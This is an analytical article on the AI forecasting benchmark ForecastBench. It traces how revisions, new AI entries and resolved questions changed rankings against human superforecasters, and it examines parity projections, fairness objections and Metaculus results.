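Many outside entries give forecasts very close to market prices. Dominus counted how often the top 30 entries were within half a percentage point of a market price. The share was 67% for the entry red-lizard and 58% for blue-turtle. These systems may be copying prices.

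These numbers alone can't show whether a forecaster used the market price. Many market questions have prices near 0% or 100%, so a competent forecaster who never saw the price would often give nearly the same answer. If the market gives an event a 1% chance and a forecaster independently says 1%, the forecast counts as a match. The share of matches also rises steeply with a wider cutoff.

The case against GPT-4.5 is stronger because FRI wrote its prompt and knows that the price was in it. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, and FRI has no paired runs of their systems with and without the price. For these systems, a close match to the market price could come from the freeze value, a live price the system found on the day, or the system's own research.

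A forecaster can also consider the price and decide that it is correct. The superforecasters saw the freeze value on all 90 of their market questions, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

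## How revisions and new entries changed the rankings

The superforecasters have made no forecasts for ForecastBench since July 2024, but the gap between them and the best AI entry keeps changing. A forecaster's rank can change when FRI revises the formula, new entries join, or more questions resolve. These often happened together, so only some of the changes in the rankings can be traced to a single cause.

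### October 2025: the public falls to 22nd

When FRI introduced difficulty-adjusted scores and its two leaderboards, the superforecasters ranked first on the tournament leaderboard with 0.081. The best AI model was GPT-4.5, with 0.101. The public median had fallen from second a year earlier to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues concluded that leading models forecast better than non-experts.

Three changes probably contributed to the public's fall in the rankings. Many new models had joined during the year. Some of the 2024 market questions, which FRI had first scored against the crowd's latest probability, now had real outcomes, and FRI was using a new scoring formula. FRI does not appear to have published a ranking of the same forecasts under both formulas, so the effect of the new one cannot be isolated.

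*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* proves that the formula cannot reorder forecasters who answered the same questions, so it left the public and the superforecasters in the same order. It could have changed the public's rank relative to models that answered later rounds.

The public probably fell in the rankings mainly because models improved. In 2024 the public was only 0.001 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a slightly better model was enough to push it out of second place. A drop of twenty places required more improvement, but models had progressed quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted score of 0.131, 0.030 worse than GPT-4.5's. That difference is larger than the 0.025 that separated the public from the superforecasters in 2024.

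The newest models were not yet on the leaderboard. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025, and because of the 50-day wait it was not due to appear until 20 October.

### January 2026: outside teams take second place

FRI opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams in October 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January, two outside entries, a preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and one from Cassi AI, were tied for second place, ahead of every model FRI ran itself. The superforecasters were still first, by 0.017.

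xAI's method was simple. It gave Grok the question, web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running Python code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system was more elaborate. It broke each question into sub-questions, searched for recent information, collected forecasts from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and had another model weigh their reasoning and produce a final answer. On market questions, if that answer was far from the market price, a model could review and change it.

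This last step improved Cassi's overall score by nearly 0.01. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so the improvement on those questions must have been nearly 0.02, which is more than Cassi's overall gap to the superforecasters.

The change at the top came from new entries. Grok ranked above GPT-4.5 in January, even though its score of 0.102 was slightly worse than GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October. Scores had worsened in general, probably because harder questions had resolved, and the superforecasters' score went from 0.081 to about 0.085. The gap between the superforecasters and the best AI is therefore a better measure of progress than the scores alone, and it shrank from 0.020 to 0.017.

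### The projected date of parity

FRI also projects when AI will match the superforecasters. It fits a straight line to the scores of the best models over time and finds where the line reaches the superforecasters' score.

| Announced | Scale | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
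| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

Between January and March the date moved back by four months on the same scale, although the gap was 0.017 both times. FRI did not explain this. The line depends on only a few models, so small changes in their scores as questions resolve can noticeably change its slope.

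The move from March to May 2027 is the only change that came from a new formula alone. Switching to the Brier Index kept forecasters in the same order, but a trend that is linear on one scale is curved on the other. Suppose the best model's Brier score fell from 0.12 to 0.10 over the past year, and the superforecasters' score is 0.08. At the same rate, the model needs another 12 months to match them. On the Brier Index, the model gained 3.0 points last year, from 65.4 to 68.4, and needs 3.3 more to reach 71.7, which takes about 13 months.

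Because of the square root, steady progress in Brier scores looks like accelerating progress on the index, and a straight line drawn through past index values misses that acceleration. Kučinskas and colleagues call the shift a modeling artifact and say they have no strong evidence that progress is more linear on one scale than on the other. They also note that the intervals assume progress stays linear. If it speeds up or levels off, the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

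### Spring 2026: three DeepMind entries fall back

In March 2026, four entries from Google DeepMind ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions. By 13 April, three of the four had dropped below them. Good Judgment attributed this to newly resolved questions and described the early lead as "noise in a small sample."

Newly resolved questions are almost certainly the main cause of the reversal. The Brier Index couldn't have changed the order, and new entries could have affected it only slightly, by changing the estimates of question difficulty. But the reversal may not have been pure chance, because a system that is better at short-range forecasts would fall in the rankings once its one-month forecasts began to resolve.

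On the tournament leaderboard, the superforecasters still led on both kinds of question in April, with their widest lead on market questions.

### July 2026: FRI says parity is likely

The superforecasters were still first overall on 6 July, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Lightning Rod, which develops forecasting models, was fourth with 67.7. Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters.

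FRI based this on a test of whether each leading system could be as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would do at least this well relative to the system about 41% of the time. By convention, researchers reject equality when the p-value is below 0.05, and all four are well above that.

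With little data, a test will usually fail to reject equality even when two forecasters differ. The superforecasters' market score depends on fewer than 60 resolved questions, so failing to reject equality doesn't show that the forecasters are equal. The p-values of around 0.15 are weak evidence that the superforecasters are still better than those systems. The result for Cassi gives almost no reason to think that either Cassi or the superforecasters are better.

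The July announcement used an easier standard than FRI's projections. It required only that the remaining gap between the AI and superforecaster scores be statistically insignificant, while the projected date is when the trend in AI scores reaches the superforecasters' score. The announcement therefore doesn't show that the May 2027 projection was ten months too late.

On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. Dominus reports that it first did so on 29 June, exactly 50 days after Cassi submitted it on 10 May and the first day it could appear. The new entry is enough to explain the new ranking, without a new formula or a change in the superforecasters' results.

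In August, Cassi's margin over the market price was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', but the margin of error on that lead is about 0.024, five times as large. That figure combines the 95% intervals that Dominus calculated for the two and assumes that their errors are independent, which is reasonable because they answered different questions. Cassi could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than the superforecasters on market questions.

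The separate projections for each type of question were close. In January, FRI projected that AI systems would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August 2026. It now says that they did so on dataset questions in May, and Cassi took the lead on market questions at the end of June.

In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, up from only one shortly before. The spring reversal is a reason for caution, but all 17 are unlikely to have been just lucky. A more serious concern is that they are all measured against the same superforecaster score, which FRI has to extrapolate from 2024. If that extrapolation makes the superforecasters look slightly worse than they are, all 17 entries benefit.

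### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after FRI's announcement, argues that the comparison is unfair to the superforecasters. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Lightning Rod has an interest in the opposite one.

Its main objection is that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts frozen in July 2024. FRI agrees on the facts and cautions that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead. A frozen baseline can show whether AI has reached superforecasters' 2024 level, provided the difficulty adjustment works, but it can't show how AI compares with superforecasters today, who may have improved, perhaps by using AI themselves.

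Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams outperform individuals, and that they had little chance to update their forecasts. The first complaint is partly right, since the superforecasters had some discussion but didn't work as organized teams. Good Judgment uses at least 16 people per question even for a basic commission, twice the average in the 2024 round, so a stronger human benchmark is clearly possible. The lack of updating matters less, since AI entries can't revise their forecasts after the due date either.

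Another objection, from Good Judgment, is that two of FRI's example market questions are really dataset questions, because sports databases and climate records can settle them. The questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Two examples don't show how common such questions are, and a question can be easy to settle but still hard to forecast. Even so, the examples weaken the case for treating a lead on market questions as evidence of judgment.

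In an FRI survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of the superforecasters doubted that this would mean much. One warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This concern applies to Cassi's lead on market questions, because Cassi's system is the best of several hundred entries.

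A reader of Bastani and colleagues' October announcement made the opposite complaint, that the comparison is unfair to AI because it sets a single model against a group's median, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. This was a good objection to the comparison with FRI's own model runs. It applies less to the leading outside entries, because Cassi combines several models and xAI averages eight forecasts. But ForecastBench's headline comparison still doesn't show whether the best AI would beat a typical superforecaster working alone.

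### Evidence from outside ForecastBench

Metaculus, one of the platforms that supply ForecastBench's market questions, runs a tournament that avoids several of these problems. Teams of people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, so comparing them requires no extrapolation. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its professional forecasters had won every quarterly competition "by a large margin." The margin was large in the second quarter of 2025, when they beat the AI team by 20 points per question, but it fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026.

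*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest results on 1 December. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the data give no real indication of which team is better. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

The Metaculus Cup, where people and bots also compete on the same questions, supports the same conclusion. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots ranked first, fourth and fifth on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

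Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times test of forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system in that test only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen events, all of the same kind. The Metaculus results are better evidence about forecasting in general, and they support FRI's view that the remaining gap is small.

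### What FRI promised for fall 2026

For fall 2026, FRI announced a new superforecaster round, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions. Forecasters answer a quantile question with a value instead of a probability, for example the weekly change in Apple's share price that has a 95% chance of not being exceeded.

FRI does not appear to have released any of these by early December. Alexander (2026) published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November after conversations with people at FRI. It still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ForecastBench.

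On 11 August, Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions by one index point. A new superforecaster round would let people and current AI systems answer the same questions for the first time since 2024, so FRI could compare them directly instead of linking them through older models.
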